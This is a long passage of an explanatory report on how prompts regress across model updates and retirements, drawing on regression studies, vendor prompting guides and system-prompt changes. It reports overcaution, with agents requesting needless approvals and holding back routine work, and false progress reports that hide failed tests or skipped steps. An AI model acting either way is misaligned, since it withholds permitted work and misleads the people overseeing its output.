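The severe regressions mostly affected requirements that the prompts didn't state. The rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement dropped by more than 20 percentage points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as for stated requirements. Even between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, when the prompt didn't ask for these things, the model became 48% less likely to make product descriptions easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

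Chance may explain many of the smaller regressions. Yang and colleagues drew one output for each prompt and request, so each rate is based on 100 outputs. If a requirement's true rate stayed at 80%, its measured rate would still fall by at least one point in nearly half of all comparisons. The 22.9% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often updates make things worse. The severe regressions are much better evidence. Even at a true rate of 50%, where chance variation is largest, a drop of more than 20 points would occur by chance in only about one comparison in 500.

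About 40% of the 60 requirements were conditional, meaning they applied only to some requests. These may have fared worse than these numbers show, because a conditional requirement passes automatically whenever it doesn't apply, which makes any drop look smaller. Suppose 40% of travel requests are for foreign trips, and an update cuts visa warnings on those trips from 90% to 45%. The satisfaction rate over all requests falls only from 96% to 78%. That 18-point drop wouldn't count as severe, even though the assistant now gives half as many visa warnings.

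If severe drops are independent and each requirement left out of a prompt has a 5.9% risk, a prompt that leaves out ten has about a 46% chance of at least one severe drop per update, and about an 84% chance over three updates. These figures are rough because real drops are probably not independent, since one change in style can affect several requirements.

Unstated requirements are a problem partly because models often meet them anyway. In 41.1% of cases where a prompt omitted a requirement, the model still met it at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones like the visa rule. A developer whose first few itineraries all mention visas has no obvious reason to add a visa rule until an update removes the warnings.

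The loss can also be hard to spot. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs a developer must read to have a 95% chance of noticing a problem:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r × f × d)

where r is the share of requests to which the requirement applies, f is how often the model then fails it, and d is the chance that the reader notices. If 40% of requests are for foreign trips, the model omits the warning on a quarter of them, and the reader always notices, N is 29. Few people read 29 itineraries after every update, and a reader who isn't thinking about visas will need more than that.

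Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on health advice and lesson plans. Unstated requirements again regressed more often than stated ones (4.3% versus 2.3%), though both rates were low. They report that their findings also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025.

### Why not state everything?

Models comply less reliably when a prompt states many requirements, as Vasileva's tests also showed, so putting all 20 in the prompt does not fully solve the problem. In Yang and colleagues' study, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

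About 11% of requirement pairs conflicted, meaning that stating one requirement lowered the rate at which the other was met by more than five points. For example, a code explanation for beginners has less room for error handling and software dependencies. But many of the losses had no such explanation. With the longer prompt, Llama 3.3 became 64 points less likely to mention that a form of transport might be seasonal or unavailable, and it is hard to see what in a travel itinerary would conflict with that.

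A developer can shorten a prompt by leaving out whatever the current model does by default. One optimizer that Yang and colleagues built automates this by trying different subsets of the requirements and keeping the one with the best average over all 20, including those left out of the prompt. It raised the average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. The average for travel advice rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the other two tasks.

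A prompt shortened this way is tailored to one version of one model. It omits the requirements that the model meets without being told, and how often the model meets those is more likely to drop severely after an update. Shortening the prompt can still be worthwhile, but the developer has to keep testing every requirement, including those the prompt no longer mentions.

### Tursio's search product

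Prompts in a working product are messier than those in a laboratory. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of Tursio, a company whose software lets employees search business databases in ordinary language. The software makes an average of 33 language-model calls to turn each question into database operations. Tursio built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023. When OpenAI announced that model's retirement, the company moved to GPT-4.5-preview, and when OpenAI retired that one too, it moved to GPT-4.1. Tursio's timing was unlucky, but *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) also reports a migration roughly every 12 months for another company's products.

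Tripathi and colleagues ran the old prompts on all three models and counted how many of the product's tests passed.

| Model | Old prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.3% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 100% |

The comparison favours the oldest model. Tursio had adjusted its software until every test passed on GPT-4-32k, so the newer models could only match that score or fall below it, even if they answered some questions better. The drop to 98% is evidence that the old prompts didn't fit GPT-4.1 perfectly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 made the product worse overall.

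If the tests were representative, a 2% failure rate would mean about 20 new errors per thousand questions, which is still serious for a product that handles thousands of questions a day. Users might also not notice these errors. GPT-4.1 tended to leave out sorting by date when someone asked for a trend "over time", and it sometimes used column names that didn't exist in the database. GPT-4.5-preview made similar errors and also printed remarks such as "could not find", which the rest of the software couldn't read.

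Many of the fixes spelled out requirements that the old prompts had left implicit. The original prompt for extracting filters had some examples and a few short instructions, such as to put underscores in column names and not to quote them. The new version also specifies the exact output format, instructs the model to infer columns that the question only implies, and states what to return when there are no filters. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding, since GPT-4-32k had been meeting these requirements without instructions.

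Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts until the failing tests passed, so the final 100% pass rate doesn't show how well the new prompts handle questions outside the tests. They recognised the problem and built a separate set of 110 questions from real use for future migrations.

The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says its new procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks. This is one company's own account, and some of the saving may come from practice. A couple of weeks is also much more than 10 hours. A travel assistant with one system prompt should take less work than a product with dozens of model calls, but a developer's first migration is likely to overrun.

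### An old prompt can improve and still waste a better model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of a new model's benefit people get with an old prompt. They gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it with an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which one. A program scored each result by its similarity to the target.

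The DALL-E 3 group came closer to the targets. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, the total gain splits into two parts:

[Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The better model accounted for 51% of the gain, and the prompts people wrote for it accounted for the other 49%. Results with the old prompts therefore improved, but only by about half as much as with the new ones.

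A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, and this erased 58% of the gain. The rewriting was meant to improve the images, but it could add details that weren't in the picture they were trying to copy. Because people in the experiment were copying pictures and wrote a new prompt for each attempt, a system prompt for text may behave quite differently.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, provide similar figures for programming tasks. They ran prompts used with GPT-4o on three other models, first unchanged and then adapted to each model. GPT-5 adapted the prompts after analyzing how the best prompts for the old and new models differed on other programming tasks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first try across five benchmarks.

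| New model | GPT-4o, old prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 45.1 | 63.5 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.1 | 37.2 | 42.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of keeping an old prompt as "common and severe". They compare it with the best prompt for the new model, and every row shows a loss by that measure. A developer moving from GPT-4o to o3 would still have gained 18 points with the old prompt, and adapting it would have added another five or six. Keeping the old prompt therefore gave about three-quarters of the possible gain, a larger share than in the image experiment. Most of the gain came from three benchmarks of hard problems, where GPT-4o did badly. On MBPP, which has easier problems, o3 scored two points lower than GPT-4o with the same prompt.

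Moving to Llama 3.1 made the results worse, and adapting the prompt recovered only part of the loss. Llama 3.1 is weaker than GPT-4o at programming, so perhaps no prompt can close the gap. The developer might accept the remaining loss in exchange for a cheaper model.

### Moving a prompt between models

Switching from one company's model to another's is a harsher test of a prompt than an update. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested such switches at Amazon in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*. The models had to extract details such as a laptop's screen size or a shirt's colour from product listings. On text alone, adapting the prompt to each new model raised the F1 score by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over reusing the old prompt word for word, and the stronger models gained least.

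Their results also include a comparison close to an ordinary upgrade. With the same unadapted prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 77.7% and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.9%. The newer model was right slightly more often when it gave an answer, but it found fewer of the details. With an adapted prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 77.5%, almost level with the older model on the unadapted prompt. The adapted prompt cost about three times as much per listing, so a team might reasonably keep the unadapted prompt or the older model.

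In this work, the description of the task carried over well, while rules about the output format needed changes more often. That matches the trouble with GPT-4's code in 2023 and some of the failures at Tursio. For the travel assistant, "warn about visas on foreign trips" should be more likely to keep working after a model change than a rule requiring a particular layout.

Prompts that an optimizer has tuned to one model may work less well on other models than plain prompts do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized a system prompt for each of 11 models and tried each prompt on the other ten. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. Using a prompt optimized for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with the model's own starting prompt. An optimizer adds instructions to prevent one model's mistakes, which another model may not make. The average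 loss is small, though, and most answers stayed the same.

Researchers disagree about whether the same prompts work best for different models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a study in which prompt rankings agreed only weakly between models, scoring 0.238 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. It also cites evidence that the best template often differs even within a model family. But Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *S2LPP*, found that the prompts that worked best were consistent across model sizes for question answering and for judging whether one statement follows from another. They used a small model to pick prompts for a larger one.

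Both results could be right. A clear question probably works better than a muddled one on almost any model, so a ranking that includes some bad prompts will tend to carry over. The order of the best few prompts is more likely to depend on the model. Wang and colleagues found large losses on programming tasks when they moved heavily optimized prompts between different sizes of Llama or Qwen, but they measured the losses against a prompt optimized for the target model, which is a stricter comparison.

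Text prompts can at least run on any model, but the trained vectors used in prompt tuning are tied to one set of weights. Zhao, Gao and colleagues report in *Don't Start Over* that these vectors become obsolete when the base model changes.

### Evidence from newer models

Results from 2026 also show newer models doing better on average but failing on some items that older models got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge whether search results were relevant, and kept the prompts fixed across successive versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the correct labels more often than Gemini 3.1 did. But with one of the prompts, it got wrong 5.7% of the items that the older version had got right. Another prompt led to much higher rates of these regressions in nearly every model family, so the choice of prompt affects how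 well an application works after an update.

The study also measured updates in reverse. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. If the versions had differed only by chance, the two rates would have been about equal. This update brought many more gains than losses, but the 6.7% would still matter to a team that relied on those judgements. It would matter even more if the model was a validator, because an update to a judge model can change the travel assistant's scores when the assistant hasn't changed.

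Whether an update counts as a regression can depend on how strictly the validator scores outputs. On a test of instruction following, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* found that the latest update in its study lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under looser scoring. Small deviations can still account for almost an entire regression, three years after a few extra marks stopped GPT-4's code from running. A developer has to decide which deviations matter in the product before interpreting the score.

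If a team could predict which items will regress, it could test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a predictor in five updates within model families. The new model's confidence predicted regressions best on multiple-choice questions and easier maths. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to an answer worked better. The old model's confidence alone couldn't explain which items changed, much as Ma and colleagues had found with their unanimous answers. A team therefore can't safely skip the items that the old model always got right.

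Some evidence from agents suggests that differences between models exceed ordinary variation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents still complied with the rules after testers put pressure on them. Gemma complied 97.1% of the time and GLM 93.8%, a difference of 3.3 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.2. Reloading the same model made no significant difference. The study compared different models rather than successive versions of one, and all of them complied often, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would fare after an update.

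The evidence is weakest for the newest models and for long prompts, where a developer in late 2026 most needs it. The only study here that followed dozens of separate requirements through updates used models from 2024, with a further check on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and none of these studies tested a prompt written for an earlier model on any of them. Most of the test prompts were also short, with one request and one answer. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of a system prompt of several thousand words in long conversations across successive versions of a current model.

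## Why does the same prompt give different results on a new model?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompting guides with most of their new models. The guides explain which old instructions cause problems and why. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to nine guides for particular models. When Anthropic names a model in describing a technique, it advises developers to treat the technique as measured on that model and to retest it before using it on another.

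The companies rarely publish the tests behind their guides, and both want customers to upgrade. But neither has an obvious reason to invent faults in its own new models, so their reports of problems are probably more reliable than their reports of improvements.

### More literal reading

Few prompts express exactly what their author wants, so a model has to infer the rest. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, earlier models inferred a prompt's intent fairly freely, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow the wording more closely. The company warned that developers would have to adapt some prompts, but expected that adding one firm, clarifying sentence would almost always be enough.

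Suppose the travel assistant's prompt includes the line "Always end with a visa reminder," which its author wrote with foreign trips in mind. When a traveller from Toronto plans a weekend in Montreal, a model that infers the author's intent omits the reminder, while a more literal model includes it. Switching from the first model to the second makes the product worse in this case, even though the second is better at following instructions.

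OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* also describes the model as literal and thorough. OpenAI advises developers to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions. For judgement calls, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends telling the model how to decide.

Anthropic may have had the same trouble with its own chatbot. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the instructions for Claude Fable 5 with those for its successor. The older instructions asked for one tool call to find a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Anthropic replaced that paragraph with an instruction to make as many calls as the model needs "to answer well, and no more".

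Breunig suspects that Claude had been following the numbers too literally. He also suggests the new model may have better judgement, or Anthropic may have trained it specifically on search. Anthropic doesn't publish this part of the prompt, so he worked from a leaked copy. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

Literal reading also affects skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Breunig describes how the writer Mike Taylor used an old slide-making skill with Fable and got terrible results. The slides became much better after Taylor deleted a good part of the instructions. This is one person's experience with one file, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly warns that skills for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.

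A more capable model often can't work around a clumsy skill by itself because it can't tell a rule the developer still wants from one that nobody remembered to delete.

Newer models may also be better at guessing what a prompt leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, that model is better at inferring the user's goal and how much work the user wants. A model could do this and still read prompts literally if it follows explicit rules closely and guesses only where there are none. Unnecessary rules would then do more harm than before, while missing instructions might do less, although Yang and colleagues' results on unstated requirements are a good reason not to count on the latter.

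### Changed defaults

An instruction like "be concise" shortens answers relative to what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose it shortens the travel assistant's itineraries by 40%. If the old model's itineraries would average 300 words without the instruction, they average 180 with it, just under the 200-word limit. If the new model's would average 180 words, the instruction reduces them to 108, and the model may cut the visa warning. An explicit limit of 200 words is less sensitive to the model's default length.

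OpenAI warns that because GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, instructions such as "Be concise" may be unnecessary and can make answers too brief. It suggests specifying what a short answer must keep, such as required facts and caveats, and what the model should cut first, such as introductions and generic reassurance. For the travel assistant, the instruction could be "Keep the visa reminder and cut the introduction first."

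Defaults don't always change in the same direction from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed answers with lists and tables. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models and again advises developers to reconsider "be concise". A team that deleted the phrase for GPT-5.6 may therefore have wanted to restore it for GPT-6 Astra and delete it again for GPT-6.2 Astra.

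Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives an example from agents that work for a long time without supervision. Some earlier Claude models sent so many progress updates that developers added lines to their prompts such as "hold all findings for the final response." Fable 5.1 sends fewer updates by default, so an agent with the old line may go quiet for minutes at a time. The guide advises removing such lines before adding any request for updates.

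### Rules that have outlived their purpose

Many rules in a prompt exist to prevent a fault in one model. If training removes that fault from a new model, the rule stays in the prompt and still has its side effects.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a prompt rule written for older models. Anthropic once instructed Claude Code, its programming agent, to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some tasks, since complicated code may need a longer explanation, but accepted the trade-off because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

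Suppose the old model writes bad comments in 30% of tasks without the rule, and the rule itself gives the wrong result in 5%. Adding the rule lowers the old model's error rate to 5%. If the new model writes bad comments in only 2% of tasks without the rule, adding the same rule raises its error rate to 5%.

Anthropic also removed repetition. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed an instruction twice, or gave more weight to text near the end of the input, so Claude Code explained some tools in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions. For the newer models, the descriptions are enough. Anthropic also removed examples of tool use because it found that they limited what the newest models would try.

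In total, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Such evaluations usually check whether the code works, and comments don't affect that. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could still program without the deleted rules, but weaker evidence that users liked the comments.

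There is better evidence that extra instructions once helped. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI recommended three short reminders for agents: keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan before each tool call. Together they raised the model's score by "close to 20%" on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. OpenAI doesn't say whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score, but either would be a large gain.

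For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave nearly the opposite advice. It explained that old prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, that detail can make answers mechanical or stop the model from finding a better approach.

### Repeated cautions

Agents can do damage, so developers tend to add a warning after each incident. A prompt may then contain several versions of "ask first" and "wait for approval". According to OpenAI, repeating such instructions can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user clearly expected.

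OpenAI suggests one short policy instead. When a user asks for a change, the agent can make it and run harmless checks without asking. It needs confirmation before it writes to outside systems, destroys anything, buys anything or substantially expands the task. Three scattered warnings against booking might make the travel assistant ask permission to compare hotels, whereas one precise rule would let it compare them without asking.

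OpenAI doesn't explain why repetition has this effect. Plausibly, repetition leads the model to treat caution as a general priority and apply it to actions the developer didn't have in mind.

GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than earlier models even without such warnings. It is also more sensitive to skills and to files such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions for a software project. A vague or contradictory line in one of these files can make it stop early. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the line that made it pause. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but a developer can check whether the quoted line exists and delete it if it is useless.

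Anthropic reports a similar problem in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which has a section on keeping caution "from piling up" in agents that request unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

The suggested fixes can cause problems too. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6 Astra, intended to reduce needless pauses, tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks. A visa reminder fits that description, because the traveller did not ask for it and may not have a visa problem. A developer who added the sample to the travel assistant's prompt to reduce pauses could therefore lose the reminders.

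### Changed settings

A model's output also depends on settings outside the prompt, and these can change with the model. The most important is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Both companies use levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", but the amount of thinking at a given level varies between models.

At medium effort, Fable 5.1 roughly matches Fable 5 at a lower cost. Fable 5.2 at low effort scores close to Fable 5.1 at higher effort levels. A team that keeps its old effort setting may therefore pay for thinking it doesn't need, so Anthropic advises retesting effort levels after each model change. OpenAI recommends that teams moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 compare their current level with the one below it.

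More reasoning effort can also make an old prompt work less well. With GPT-5.5, it can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searches if the instructions conflict or don't make clear when to stop. In Claude Code, Anthropic found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, skills and users each contributed instructions. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

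At lower effort, Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop before finishing a long task. Developers also cannot always replace the effort setting with a prompt instruction. When Anthropic instructed Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, the model still deliberated first at medium effort and above.

Other settings disappear altogether. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept a temperature, the setting that controls how random outputs are. An application that used a low temperature to get nearly the same answer every time can't do so on this model. Its tests will also need more repetitions to distinguish a regression from chance.

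Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also changed the position of instructions that developers send in a separate field of the request, placing them after the rest of the input. Moving instructions can affect how a model responds, even if the text stays the same. With GPT-4.1 and very long documents, for example, OpenAI found that instructions worked better above the document than below it.

The new position also raises cost, because instructions that come after the user's input no longer benefit from prompt caching. OpenAI recommends moving permanent instructions into a developer message at the start of the input.

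A new model's safeguards can cause it to refuse an instruction that worked on an older one. Many old prompts ask the model to explain its reasoning. On Fable 5, a request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, because Anthropic's safety software is designed to prevent people from extracting it. If the developer has set Claude Opus 4.8 to answer refused requests automatically, one such line in an old prompt can send many requests there instead of to the model the developer chose. Anthropic advises checking old prompts for these lines before migrating.

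### What OpenAI advised from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2

The table traces two habits and the main advice on prompts through five of OpenAI's guides.

| Model | Length of answers | Stopping to ask | Advice on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No general change reported | Can stop early without a reminder to continue | Check how each instruction reads literally |
| GPT-5.5 | Concise and direct | No general change reported | Start again from the smallest prompt that works |
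| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 | Persistent, but repeated cautions cause needless requests | Start from a working prompt and remove one group of instructions at a time |
| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, with lists and tables | Asks more questions than earlier models | Audit skills and other instruction files |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise than earlier models | May propose a next step and wait | Reconsider "be concise" and tell the model to keep working |

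OpenAI recommended reminding GPT-4.1 to keep going, then described GPT-5.6 as persistent by default. It later offered several new versions of the reminder for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but for a different reason. OpenAI had designed GPT-6 Astra to consult the user more, which is useful if someone is there to answer but a nuisance otherwise.

OpenAI has also given conflicting advice on which prompt to start from. For GPT-5.5, it told developers to start with a fresh, minimal prompt rather than carry over every old instruction. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, found it interesting that OpenAI recommended this over trusting prompts optimized for earlier models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI told developers to start with a prompt that already works and trim it.

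Rewriting the prompt from scratch removes clutter, but it also discards rules that someone added after a real failure. If no test covers that failure, it may return unnoticed. Trimming the existing prompt is slower, but it keeps those rules until a developer decides to remove them. Trimming seems safer for a product with a long history and few tests.

### Do shorter prompts work better?

In its advice for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks.

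Part of the token saving may be automatic. An agent processes its system prompt again at every step, so a shorter prompt reduces the total even if the agent does the same work. The higher scores are more interesting because a shorter prompt doesn't guarantee them.

However, OpenAI compared long and short prompts on one model. To find out whether GPT-5.6 made long prompts obsolete, it would have to run both prompts on an older model too and calculate

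[Q(new, short) − Q(new, long)] − [Q(old, short) − Q(old, long)]

where Q is the score for a given model and prompt. OpenAI's figures cover only the first bracket. If the second is just as large, the long prompts were already a mistake on the old model. This is quite possible, given how much adding rules reduced compliance in Vasileva's and Eliav's tests. If the second bracket is negative, the long prompts once helped and the new model has outgrown them.

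The GPT-4.1 reminders suggest that added instructions can help an older model, but OpenAI hasn't reported how the same reminders affect GPT-5.6. Similarly, Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt but didn't publish the shorter prompt's results on older models.

Anthropic seems to think that some models still need the rules. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, an article in the Product Compass newsletter, reports the length of the system prompts that Claude Code sent to different models. For Opus 4.8, the prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the rules against comments and unnecessary error handling. The newsletter made these measurements itself, and they show Anthropic's choices rather than its test results. Still, a developer who moves an application to a cheaper model may have to put old rules back.

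A shorter prompt isn't always better, since Tursio had to lengthen its prompts to get its product working on GPT-4.1. Removing duplicate rules and obsolete corrections is different from removing requirements. GPT-5.6 may not need a second reminder to be careful, but the prompt still has to specify that a particular company wants underscores in its column names.

### When an old prompt should still work

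Some model updates don't require rewriting prompts. Anthropic told developers that their Fable 5 prompts "should perform well on Claude Fable 5.1 without changes". It published no figures to support this expectation, but it had recently advised customers to review and cut their prompts for Fable 5, so it doesn't recommend the same approach for every update.

Anthropic follows that sentence with 16 symptoms that developers might notice, from long, dense prose to agents that rewrite a whole file to make a small change. A prompt can work well on average and still have one of these problems, and a good average is little help to the developer if the travel assistant's answers suddenly include long paragraphs that nobody reads.

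Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. OpenAI told developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and "not a drop-in replacement", even though the version number rose only from 5.4 to 5.5. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2, another update that looks small, includes a section on reviewing instructions from Fable 5.1.

### Prompts as temporary corrections

AI companies also use prompts to correct faults in their own models. Retraining a model takes time and can cause new problems, but a company can add a sentence to its chatbot's system prompt in minutes. Breunig calls these additions "hot fixes", the programmers' term for quick repairs to software already in use.

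Anthropic has acknowledged using prompts this way. In its assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, it reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the chatbot's system prompt had largely fixed them. For Fable 5.1, it also added a rule that Claude must not tell people self-harm works or helps, even if they say so themselves.

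According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these corrections apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the API, the service through which developers send requests from their own software. A developer who tries an idea in the Claude app and then builds it on the API is therefore using the same model without them. If the idea works less well on the API, the missing system prompt could be the reason.

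The table compares some of the rules in Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude Fable 5 (2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (2026).

| Subject | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points in reports | Only if the user asks for a list or ranking | If the user asks or they make complex material clearer |
| "Genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | No rule | Avoid these words |
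| Length | Casual answers can be short | Keep answers brief and focused |
| Questions to the user | No more than one per answer | No stated limit |
| Encouraging users to keep talking | Never | Not when the user wants to leave |

Breunig also looked at the prompts for four Opus models, from 4.6 to 5, and found that Anthropic added and removed instructions between versions. These included rules against emojis, actions between asterisks, and the words "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually". Breunig thinks Anthropic trains many of these habits out of each new model and then drops the rules. Sometimes a habit returns and Anthropic has to restore the rule, as it did for those three words.

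Anthropic also dropped and later restored Claude's permission not to apologise. The Opus 4.5 prompt said that Claude "doesn't need to apologize" to people who are unnecessarily rude (Willison, 2025), and Anthropic added the same line to two other models' prompts in November 2025. Fable 5's prompt warned against excessive apology but didn't include the line. Instead, it let Claude end an abusive conversation after one warning. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic restored the permission and removed the passage about ending conversations.

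A rule that disappears from the published system prompt may have moved to an unpublished part of the model's instructions, rather than become unnecessary because of training. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations. It described detailed rules that it said came from another part of its instructions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, so this answer doesn't prove that the rules moved.

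Companies also change prompts for reasons unrelated to a model's habits. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this is a coincidence. Breunig wants to see the data behind the removal of the rule against encouraging users to keep talking. He suggests that the rule may have made conversations end too abruptly or, less charitably, reduced how much people used Claude.

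A correction can also cause a new fault. Breunig calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because they write "in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on the rule against bullet points, which came without a reason. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic relaxed the rule and explained that formatting can make a friendly or emotional conversation feel too formal.

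The explanation is plausible, since forbidding bullet points doesn't teach a model how to connect its ideas. But the rule is probably not the only cause. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 lists long, dense prose among the problems that may be noticed by API developers, who use the model without the chatbot's system prompt. Neither Breunig nor Anthropic has published a test that measures the rule's effect by having readers compare Fable 5's answers to the same questions with and without it.

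OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 offers corrections that developers can add to their prompts. During longer tasks, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. OpenAI supplies an instruction to write the final answer from scratch for a reader who hasn't seen the progress updates.

Anthropic has published a comparable correction for Fable 5, which tells the model to check every claim about its progress against a tool result and to state plainly when a test has failed or it has skipped a step. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated false progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic reports the result only for its own model, so a developer who uses the instruction with GPT-6.2 Astra would have to test it there. If the travel assistant looks up visa rules online, a similar instruction could have it tell the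 traveller when the lookup fails, instead of leaving visas out of the itinerary without explanation.

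## What does the retirement of a model do to prompted and fine-tuned applications?

When a provider retires a model, developers can send the same prompt to another model, but they lose any fine-tuned weights. Prompted and fine-tuned applications both normally stop working on the shutdown date unless someone has already switched them to another model, and developers often switch late.

### Most developers migrate after the shutdown

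Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for signs of migration and found 22,555 commits (saved code changes) from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For 3,933 of the matched commits, the model or service had shut down by the time of the study, and 72% of those 3,933 were made after the shutdown date.

Two people then checked a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Many of the others updated a list of models or switched an application to the retired model. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after, so correcting for them raised the share of late migrations to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

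The evidence only partly supports the claim in Kim's abstract that late migrators' applications had already started failing. The checkers classed 40% of genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. So perhaps a third of all migrations repaired something that had broken. However, the search couldn't find projects that broke and never recovered.

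Late fixes also took a long time. Only 27% arrived within a month of shutdown, and 55% within three months.

In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the failure, so some developers may not have known that anything was wrong. One application that identified dog breeds kept answering "Golden Retriever" because its error handling returned that answer whenever a request failed. A travel assistant that falls back on a stock itinerary could likewise go for weeks without giving a visa warning.

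### How much notice helps

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date on which a general model might shut down, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement.

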